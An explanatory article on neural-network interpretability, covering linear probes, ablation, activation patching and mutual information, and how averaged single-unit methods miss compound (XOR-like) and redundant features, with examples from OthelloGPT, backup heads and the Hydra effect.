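# Compound and redundant features in neural networks, and what averaged probing misses

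## Activations, probes, ablations and mutual information

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple components. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information those components hold and how the network uses it. In the simplest case, a single component holds the information, such as a neuron whose value rises whenever the input mentions a colour. But a network can also hold information in a combination of components, none of which shows it alone (a compound feature), or hold the same information in several components (a redundant feature). Most methods test components one at a time and report an average over many inputs, which can miss both kinds of feature.

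### Units, layers and features

A neuron takes the values of other neurons, multiplies each by a weight that training has set, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, write the output of neuron $j$ in layer $i$ on input $x$ as

$$t_j^{(i)}(x) = \sigma\Big(b_j^{(i)} + \sum_p w_{p,j}^{(i-1)}\, t_p^{(i-1)}(x)\Big),$$

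where the $w$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the function. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The number $t_j^{(i)}(x)$ is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons that work side by side on the output of the previous stage form a layer. The weights stay put once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

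Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block, which contains a layer of neurons of the kind described above, transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position from which later layers take their input. A "unit" is anything an analyst treats as one variable. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a direction (explained below) or an entry in a dictionary of features that a separate program has learned. An activity pattern is the joint state of several units on one input, including which of them are silent.

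The word "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as "this sentence is in French", or the structure inside the network that represents that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the second sense. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. The terms "compound feature" and "redundant feature" use the first sense and describe how the units represent a property of the input.

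Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. They differ from the ideal that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes for an image classifier, where one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Researchers therefore often look for a feature along a direction, which is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons.

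In a toy case with two neurons, suppose that feature A lies along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and feature B along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. An input with only A, at strength 2, gives activations of about $(1.41,\ 1.41)$, and an input with only B, at strength 2, gives $(1.41,\ -1.41)$. The first neuron has the same value in both cases. An input with both features at strength 2 gives $(2.83,\ 0)$, so the second neuron is zero, as it is when the input has neither feature. Projecting the activations onto A's direction (multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results) gives 2 when A is present at strength 2 and 0 when A is absent, whether or not B is present.

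A network would arrange things this way partly because of its architecture. Inside an MLP block, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. No operation in the residual stream singles out any axis, so a feature there may lie along any direction, as Barez and colleagues explain. The other reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a measurement along one also partly measures others. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that a network can tolerate this interference as long as each feature is rarely active. It also notes that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, when the directions are at right angles to each other but slanted relative to the neurons. The toy case is an example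 of this.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues also list representations that do not fit a straight line, so a direction is best treated as an approximation that often works. Feature A involves two units if the analyst counts neurons but only one if the analyst counts directions, so any claim that a property is "spread over several units" depends on the choice of unit.

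### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a way to study the role of each layer. The researcher leaves the network's weights alone, runs a labelled dataset through it and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The probe then learns a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

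$$\hat y = g(Wh + b)$$

predicts the label, where $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction. A probe can take in a whole layer at once, or the researcher can give it a single neuron.

To score the probe, the researcher tests it on $N$ inputs that it did not see in training. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) spells out the usual formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i).$$

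The bracketed term is 1 when the prediction for input $i$ matches the label and 0 when it does not, so accuracy is the average of this term over all inputs. If a probe has an accuracy of 0.99 on 1,000 inputs, its ten errors could be scattered at random, or they could be all ten inputs of some rare type.

High probe accuracy means that a classifier can extract the information, but the network's later layers may not use it. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the property may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. A very flexible probe may learn the task by itself, relying little on the network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this, which they credit to Hewitt and Liang. The researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

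Probe accuracy can also stop being informative when it is too high. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) applied linear probes for 164 properties to the residual stream of a model at successive stages of training. The median accuracy was 0.653 before training and 0.998 at the first trained stage. At every trained stage, between 145 and 148 of the 164 properties scored 0.99 or higher. Accuracies this close to 1 cannot be used to rank properties or layers, and a single accuracy for a whole layer does not show which neurons carry the property.

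### Ablation and activation patching

A probe leaves the network's computation as it is. Ablation interferes with it: the researcher replaces a unit's activation while the network runs and measures how the output changes. The main design choice is what to put in the unit's place. Let $Z(u)$ be the unit's activation on input $u$, and let $P$ be the distribution of inputs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the common options, among them

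$$\tilde z_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \tilde z_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}[Z(u)], \qquad \tilde z_{\text{resample}} = Z(\tilde u)\ \text{ with } \tilde u \sim P.$$

Zero ablation is the easiest to run, but zero has no special meaning for most units, and inserting it can push the network into states that don't occur in normal use. Mean ablation inserts the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation inserts its activation on another input. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these two methods delete only the information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. If every prompt in the dataset is in English, for example, a mean-ablated unit still carries the information that the text is English.

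McGrath and colleagues distinguish mean ablation, which uses the average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of different replacements. The two can disagree completely. Suppose a unit is $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and the next step squares it, so the output is always 1. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, a value it never has, and the output falls to 0. Resample ablation sets it to $+1$ or $-1$, so the output stays at 1.

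In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts and recorded the change in the score of the most likely next word. On average, the replacements removed almost all of the layer's direct contribution, but the effect varied substantially between replacements. A resample-ablation score for a single prompt is therefore already a mean, before any averaging over prompts. The result also depends on other choices. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution as decisions that researchers often leave implicit.

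Activation patching is related to ablation but more controlled, and resample ablation is one form of it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one unit with its saved value, and measures how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every unit of interest shows where the model handles the landmark. Because the two prompts share their language and grammar, units that deal only with those do not show up, but the finding covers only the difference between the chosen prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that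 changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

### Entropy and mutual information

Probes and ablations give scores in units of their own, such as a percentage of correct answers or a change in an output score. Information theory offers a common scale. Its starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a variable $Y$ with possible values $y$,

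$$H(Y) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is in base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to determine the value.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the state of a unit and $Y$ the target, meaning whatever the unit is supposed to carry information about: a property of the input, a label or the network's own output. Then

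$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either.

Timme and Lapish use a pair of linked coins as an example, and their probabilities serve just as well for a unit and a target. Suppose that the unit is active on half of all inputs and that the property is present on half of them. The unit is active with the property present on 40% of inputs and silent with it absent on another 40%. The two mismatches take up 10% each. Before looking at the unit, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the property. After looking, the odds are 80 to 20, and the remaining uncertainty is

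$$0.8\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

The unit therefore carries about 0.28 bits about the property.

The sum in the formula gives the same figure. For each matching pair of unit state and target, the logarithm is $\log_2(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.68$. For each mismatch, it is $\log_2(0.1/0.25) \approx -1.32$, which is negative because the unit's state suggests the wrong target on those inputs. Weighting by frequency gives $0.8 \times 0.68 - 0.2 \times 1.32 \approx 0.28$. Mutual information is an expectation over all pairs of activation and target, and no single input in this example has the value 0.28. Specific information is a separate quantity that measures how much information one particular state provides about the target.

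Applying the formula to a real network requires turning continuous activations into a few discrete states. Amjad and colleagues sorted each neuron's output into two bins, with the cut at zero for ReLU neurons, and counted how often each bin occurred with each class label in a validation set. Finer bins made little difference to their results. The formula also works for several units if each combination of their states is treated as one value of a joint variable. For two units, $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the information that the pair carries about the target. Unlike a linear probe, mutual information does not assume that the relationship has a particular shape, but neither method gives evidence that the network uses the information.

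### Single units and averaged scores

Researchers can lose information when they examine units one at a time and average the scores over inputs. They can make either choice without the other.

| | One score, averaged over inputs | A result for each input |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | Mutual information between one neuron and the label | Effect of ablating one attention head on one prompt |
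| Several units together | Accuracy of a probe on a whole layer | How much one activity pattern tells about the label |

Averaged probing uses one score for a whole dataset to judge what information units carry or what they do. It usually takes the form shown in the top left cell.

Examining units one at a time can mislead when the information depends on how the units relate to each other. Amjad and colleagues imagine two binary neurons, each independent of the class label, where the label is 1 exactly when the neurons differ. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the label, so the information is available only from the two together, which is called synergy. Examining each input separately does not help, because neither value of either neuron changes the odds of the label. Averaging does not hide the information, since the mutual information between the pair and the label is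 itself an average over inputs and equals the label's full entropy. Amjad and colleagues also consider redundancy, where two neurons have identical outputs. Both look important when scored separately, but the network could do without either one if the other's outgoing weights were adjusted.

Averaging over inputs can mislead when an effect differs between inputs, whether the researcher tests a single unit or a group of units together. Amjad and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of AlexNet, an image classifier. Ablating individual neurons had little effect on overall accuracy, but ablating together the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a given class cut detection of that class by more than 40% on average. A researcher who tested those ten neurons as a group but reported only overall accuracy could still have missed the effect, because a loss confined to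 one class barely changes the mean over all classes.

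## Compound features: information held only in combination

A compound feature is a property of the input that an observer can read fully only from several units together. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the class label depends on whether two neurons have different values.

### Exclusive-or

Let $a$ and $b$ be two units that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The target $y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. As with that pair of neurons, either unit alone leaves the odds of $y$ even, and the two together settle it:

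$$I(a;y)=I(b;y)=0, \qquad I(a,b;y)=1 \text{ bit}.$$

Giving a linear probe both units does not solve the problem. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the direction a linear probe learns for a class is roughly the average activation of that class minus the average of the rest. Here the patterns with $y=1$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, average to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and so do the patterns with $y=0$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The difference is zero, so the probe has no direction to learn.

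Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, shows this exactly. It finds weights $w_1, w_2$ and a constant $c$ that minimise a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. With all three at zero, the probe predicts a probability of $\tfrac12$ for every pattern, and the slope of the penalty with respect to $w_1$ is the average of $(\tfrac12-y)\,a$. Only the two patterns with $a=1$ contribute, one $-\tfrac12$ and the other $+\tfrac12$, so the slope is zero. The contributions to the slopes for $w_2$ and $c$ cancel in the same way. Since the penalty has a single minimum, training settles there, and the probe predicts $\tfrac12$ for every input.

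A threshold chosen by hand does better. The rule "$y=1$ if $a+b>0.5$" is right on three patterns and wrong on $(1,1)$. No linear rule gets all four right. Such a rule would need $c\le 0$ and $w_1+w_2+c\le 0$ for the two matching patterns, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2c\le 0$. It would also need $w_1+c>0$ and $w_2+c>0$ for the other two, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2c>0$. A linear probe therefore cannot score above 75% on a balanced XOR. A score of 75% is not evidence of XOR, because a plain "or" also achieves it.

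Real layers may hold some information only in combination. Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of each layer by their mutual information with the class label and ablated more and more of them in that order. In the first layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, this had nearly the same effect as ablating neurons in random order. The neurons in that layer varied a lot between images, but individually they carried little information about the class. The researchers believe that the layer is highly synergistic. But they did not measure what its neurons carry jointly, and a layer in which many weak clues simply add up could give the same result.

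### "A but not B"

XOR is an extreme case because neither unit alone carries any information about the target. Suppose instead that the target is 1 only when $a=1$ and $b=0$. The target must then be 0 when $a=0$, but it could be either value when $a=1$. Learning $a$ reduces the uncertainty about the target from 0.81 bits to 0.50 bits on average, so $a$ carries 0.31 bits, and so does $b$. Together they carry all 0.81 bits, more than the sum of what each carries alone. Part of the information comes from $b$ being silent, as in the combinations of firing and silence that neuroscientists have studied in the retina.

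A linear probe on both units reads this property perfectly with the rule $a-b>0.5$. A single neuron in the next layer can read it too, with a weight of $+1$ on $a$ and $-1$ on $b$. A second neuron with the signs reversed reads "B but not A", and the sum of the two is XOR:

| $a$ | $b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
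| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a network needs only two neurons and an addition to use information that a linear probe on the previous layer misses. A linear probe one layer later would detect it easily.

The words "not fully" in the definition also cover a much more common case, the distributed code, in which each of many units gives partial evidence for the same property. In the linked-coins example, a unit that matched a property on 80% of inputs carried 0.28 bits about it. If two such units make independent errors, the pair carries 0.46 bits. Neither unit alone holds all of that information, but the pair carries less than the units' combined total of 0.56 bits because their evidence partly overlaps.

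| Target | Each unit alone | Both units | Best linear rule on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 bits | 1 bit | 75% correct |
| "A but not B" | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | 100% correct |
| Property behind two noisy copies | 0.28 bits | 0.46 bits | 80% correct |

Finding that a whole layer predicts a property better than its best neuron is therefore weak evidence of synergy. A flexible enough probe would give that result for all three rows. Telling them apart requires the formal measures of synergy and redundancy.

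### Neurons that detect combinations and absences

Whether a property is compound depends on the layer. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ turns a compound feature of one layer into the state of a single unit in the next. Such neurons are easy to confuse with compound features, but they are the opposite, because each one holds the combination on its own.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for logical formulas that describe what individual neurons respond to. They studied 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then looked for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered the same regions. They scored each formula by dividing the area that both it and the neuron covered by the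 area that either covered.

One unit matched "water" with a score of 0.14, "water OR river" with 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" with 0.16. Across all units, the mean score rose from 0.059 with a single concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The fit is better but still loose, and Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a good deal of behaviour remains unexplained. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination and the other 40 were polysemantic. Ten of the 88 combinations had the form "this AND NOT that".

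A NOT in such a formula describes where the neuron is active. The unit above may be active on water that isn't blue because blue suppresses it, or merely because it responds to something that blue water lacks. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. The paper shows that a network can implement such a neuron with a negative weight on the concept and some source of positive input, as in $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$.

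To see whether training produces such neurons, they first taught a small network to say whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. They then tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the mean activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern (0.18, 0.16 and 0.03), while the effect in a vision transformer was smaller.

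Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activations, so some drop was likely, but the drop was large enough to make active suppression hard to dismiss. In the same test, patches showing the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had put after a NOT lowered the activation no more than random patches did. So, at least in these models, the older formulas did not identify what suppresses a neuron.

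Common explanation methods tend to miss suppression because they start from what is in the image. The images that most activate an "A but not B" neuron show A but never B. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look at the images that activate a neuron least and compute which parts of an image count against classes it does not belong to.

They show why this matters with photographs of skin lesions. In their training set, every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. An ordinary model relied on the patch so heavily that it got only 2% right when they reversed the association. A standard correction, which penalises the model for using the patch as evidence for "benign", raised accuracy on the reversed set to 41%. The model still classified most malignant lesions with patches as benign, because it used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Penalising both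 uses raised accuracy to 59%.

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias is largely gone, because the model matches one trained without the bias (81%) on images without patches. But its 59% on the reversed set suggests that a fair amount of the bias remains.

### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and circles

Compound features differ from several other ideas in interpretability that also involve more than one unit or property. A polysemantic neuron is the reverse case, in which several properties share one unit. Compound features are also distinct from superposition. A network with only two neurons and one target can represent an XOR without superposition, and features in superposition may each have their own direction.

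Features with several dimensions come closer to holding information only in combination. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If January sits at the rightmost point of such a circle and the other months follow at equal steps, February has the same horizontal coordinate as December and the same vertical coordinate as June. Both coordinates are therefore needed to identify every month. Yet each coordinate alone carries 2.75 of the 3.58 bits needed to identify the month, so the two overlap far more than they complement each other.

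Rotating the circle by ten degrees gives each month a unique horizontal coordinate and a unique vertical coordinate. Without noise, either coordinate then identifies the month by itself, although only the circle's orientation relative to the axes has changed.

### Synergy depends on the choice of units

The same thing happens to XOR, and it is a serious objection to any claim that a network "contains synergy". Write the two bits as $+1$ and $-1$ instead of 1 and 0, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

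$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The four patterns become:

| $a$ | $b$ | XOR | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 0 | $\sqrt2$ | 0 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 0 | $\sqrt2$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 1 | 0 | $-\sqrt2$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 0 | $-\sqrt2$ | 0 |

The XOR is 1 exactly when $u$ is zero, which is also exactly when $v$ is nonzero, so either unit alone determines it. The rotation loses no information, so the pair still carries 1 bit about the target, but that bit has changed from synergy between $a$ and $b$ to redundancy between $u$ and $v$.

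The linear probe fails here too. Any weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ is also a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, so the rotation adds no new linear rules, and the best one still gets three of the four patterns right. On $u$ alone, the patterns with $y=1$ lie in the middle and the others on both sides, so no single cut can separate them. The choice of bins for activations matters for the same reason. An analyst who sorts $u$ into "above zero" and "zero or below" will measure only 0.31 of the full bit.

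A small text classifier built for an interpretability puzzle has a layout much like that of $u$. It labels short texts for eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country, and the puzzle concerns a hidden layer of 64 neurons. Linear probes detected seven of the properties almost perfectly. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a non-linear probe scored 0.99.

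The network encodes countries along the direction for food. A text mentions food if its projection onto that direction is positive, and it mentions a country if the projection is close to zero on either side. The squared projection alone predicted "country" with a score of 0.98. This one direction carries nearly all the information about countries, but a linear probe detects none of it. The network was posed as a puzzle, so it shows that such a code can exist in a trained network but gives little evidence of how often one arises.

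How much the objection matters depends on the units. Inside an MLP block, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so synergy between two neurons involves variables that the network's own computation keeps apart. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so synergy between its 17th and 40th coordinates reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinate system.

Attention heads are an intermediate case. If a researcher treats each head's whole output as one unit, rotating that output changes neither the information the head carries alone nor the information it carries jointly with another head. Only mixing the outputs of different heads would change either, and the heads' outputs do get added in the residual stream. The division into heads is therefore natural for studying what the heads compute, but less natural for studying the layers that read the sum.

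Whether information counts as synergistic depends on the choice of units, and this is most problematic for dictionary features, because an analysis produces the units. The XOR of $a$ and $b$ is synergistic in a dictionary with entries for $a$ and $b$, but it is a simple sum in a dictionary with entries for "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$". Researchers who report synergy between dictionary features should say which dictionary they used, and their claim is stronger if it also holds in a different dictionary.

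### XOR in game-playing and language models

The choice of probe target matters as much as the choice of units. A well-studied example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from its activations far better than linear ones. The non-linear probes had almost no advantage on a network with random weights, so they were not just computing the board state themselves. This looked like evidence that the model stored the board in a non-linear form.

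Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the difficulty lay in the question. The earlier probes had sorted squares into black, white and empty. When Nanda and colleagues sorted them into "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes worked almost perfectly:

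| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A second team, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), obtained nearly the same figures for the two linear probes. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes the same pattern in earlier work on chess-playing models.

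The link to XOR is that a disc's colour follows from two facts: whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and which player that is. If black is to move, "mine" means black, and if white is to move, "mine" means white. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, speculates that the non-linear probe read these two facts and took their XOR. In support, he found that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfect. Fixing whose turn it is removes one of the two inputs, and what remains is linear. (That the linear probe for black and white also stopped at 75% is a coincidence, since its score includes empty squares, which do not involve an XOR.)

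XOR is symmetrical, so "mine" is equally the XOR of a disc's colour and the player to move, and logic alone does not determine which property is basic and which is compound. The evidence for treating "mine" as basic is that it has a linear direction and that the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues changed single squares by adding the probe's directions to the residual stream, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the board through tensor products, which combine a representation of the square with a representation of its "colour" (mine or yours). A separate probe for each square can decode the board but does not capture this shared structure.

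In the most direct work on XOR in language models, Marks made the surprising observation in 2024 that linear probes could often read the XOR of two unrelated properties. The discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* examines the experiments, which used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities. One property was whether a statement began with the name "Alice" or "Bob", and another was whether it contained the word "not". A model has no obvious need for the XOR of those two. If the XOR nevertheless has its own direction, a property that is compound in the two original directions is no longer compound once the analyst includes the third.

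One commenter suggested that the XOR is a by-product. If the same attention heads help represent both properties, the representation of each will change slightly when the other is present, and a probe can detect that change. Another pointed out that the XOR of a property with the presence of "not" might well be useful, since negation reverses the meaning of a sentence.

Replications reported in the discussion gave weaker results. On a different model, with product reviews, a commenter's probes detected the two properties with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. A probe that computes only "or" would already score 75%, so apart from the one exception in Pythia, these results do not show an XOR. All of the replications are informal, so it remains open how widely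 the finding holds.

If XOR directions are common, they should make ordinary probes less reliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for property $a$ on data in which $b$ is always absent. In that data, $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ are identical, so the probe could learn either, but the two give opposite answers when $b$ is present. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why probes often generalise anyway. In its toy network, both $a$ and the XOR can be read linearly, but the XOR needs weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for $a$. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours $a$.

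The evidence for other non-linear representations is stronger. Besides the circles for days and months, Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B. They regard these findings as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all their features as directions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported. Lee and colleagues also argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Results from OthelloGPT support the point about definitions.

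For many properties, the extra power of a non-linear probe makes little practical difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether language models and vision-language models represent directions, angles and orientations when they read descriptions of a turning viewpoint. In preliminary experiments, non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but both gave the same comparison between models and the same rise and fall of accuracy across layers. The researchers used only linear probes in their main experiments.

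## Redundant features and apparent self-repair

A redundant feature is a property of the input that an observer can read from each of several units separately. Unlike a compound feature, it is easy to find, but it is harder to tell which of those units the network relies on.

Researchers usually start to suspect redundancy when they ablate a unit that looks important and the output hardly changes. That result has at least three possible explanations, one of which involves no redundancy.

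### Copies, standbys and counterweights

Suppose that unit A adds 1 to the score of the right answer, yet removing A lowers the score by only 0.3. A second unit, B, could account for the difference in any of these ways:

- B is a simultaneous copy. It adds 0.7 all the time, and the next step caps the total at 1, much as an OR gate would.
- B is a standby. It adds nothing while A is active and 0.7 once A is gone.
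- B is a counterweight. It reads A's output and subtracts 70% of it, so removing A also removes the subtraction.

The counterweight follows an example from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

| B is a | B adds, with A intact | B adds, without A | Score with A | Score without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | +0.7 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Standby | 0 | +0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
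| Counterweight | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the score by 0.3 in every row. Tracking B as well distinguishes a copy, whose contribution doesn't change, from a standby or a counterweight, whose contributions both rise by 0.7. Telling a standby from a counterweight also requires measuring B's contribution in the intact network. A standby replaces most of what A did, while a counterweight replaces none of it and the score falls to zero.

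The three also differ in the information they carry. A standby that is inactive in the intact network may not carry the property at all. A counterweight's activation follows A's, so a probe can read the property from it as easily as from A. The two units therefore carry redundant information, even though the counterweight works against the answer.

Units whose activations rise and fall together are not necessarily redundant about a given target. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each active on half of all inputs and agree on 90% of them. Each then carries 0.53 bits about the other. But if the target is their XOR, neither alone carries any information about it (the odds stay at 10 to 90), while the two together carry all 0.47 bits. About some other property that both units track, the same pair could be highly redundant. (Information theory also uses "redundancy" for one term in a decomposition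 of what units carry jointly.)

Probes overstate the role of each redundant copy of a feature, just as separate scores did for Amjad and colleagues' two identical neurons. Single-unit ablations understate it. If two full copies each add 1 to a score capped at 1, ablating either one alone has no effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both takes the score from 1 to 0.

When A has a counterweight, ablation correctly shows that the network loses only 0.3 without A, but it would be wrong to conclude that another component took over A's function.

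### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues were the first to report compensation in language models, in a 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. For example, after "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The researchers traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated the name movers, other heads in later layers began to move the name instead. They called these heads backup name movers, and the model seemed to be keeping them as spares.

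Later findings complicated that reading. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so backup is not their only function. They also start moving names in the original task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. McDougall and colleagues found a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of whatever word the model is currently predicting. Ablating the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress, which explains part of the apparent backup.

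McGrath and colleagues found that one whole layer can compensate for another, which they named the Hydra effect. They gave a Chinchilla-family model factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds by itself to the score of the most likely next word. The ablation effect is the total change in that score when the layer undergoes the resample ablation described earlier.

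Ablating a layer should lower the score by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose input they may need. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, as if layer 20 were a backup. The other attention layers barely changed. The late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score, lowered it less, as a counterweight would.

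The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its spare capacity must have another cause. Dropout would be a natural explanation because it switches off random parts of a network during training, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

### Self-repair in whole models

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs in ordinary text and for single attention heads. They used the term "self-repair" and gave it a formula:

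$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a word's probability. $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next word's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. All three arrangements in the table above give the same value, 0.7, so the formula cannot distinguish them.

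Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn by resampling, on a million tokens of the model's training text, and repeated the measurement in other models. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the repair was incomplete, so ablation still did some damage on average. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens. When the same head was ablated, later components could make up for almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another, which improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda warn that averaging over the whole dataset hides much of this variation.

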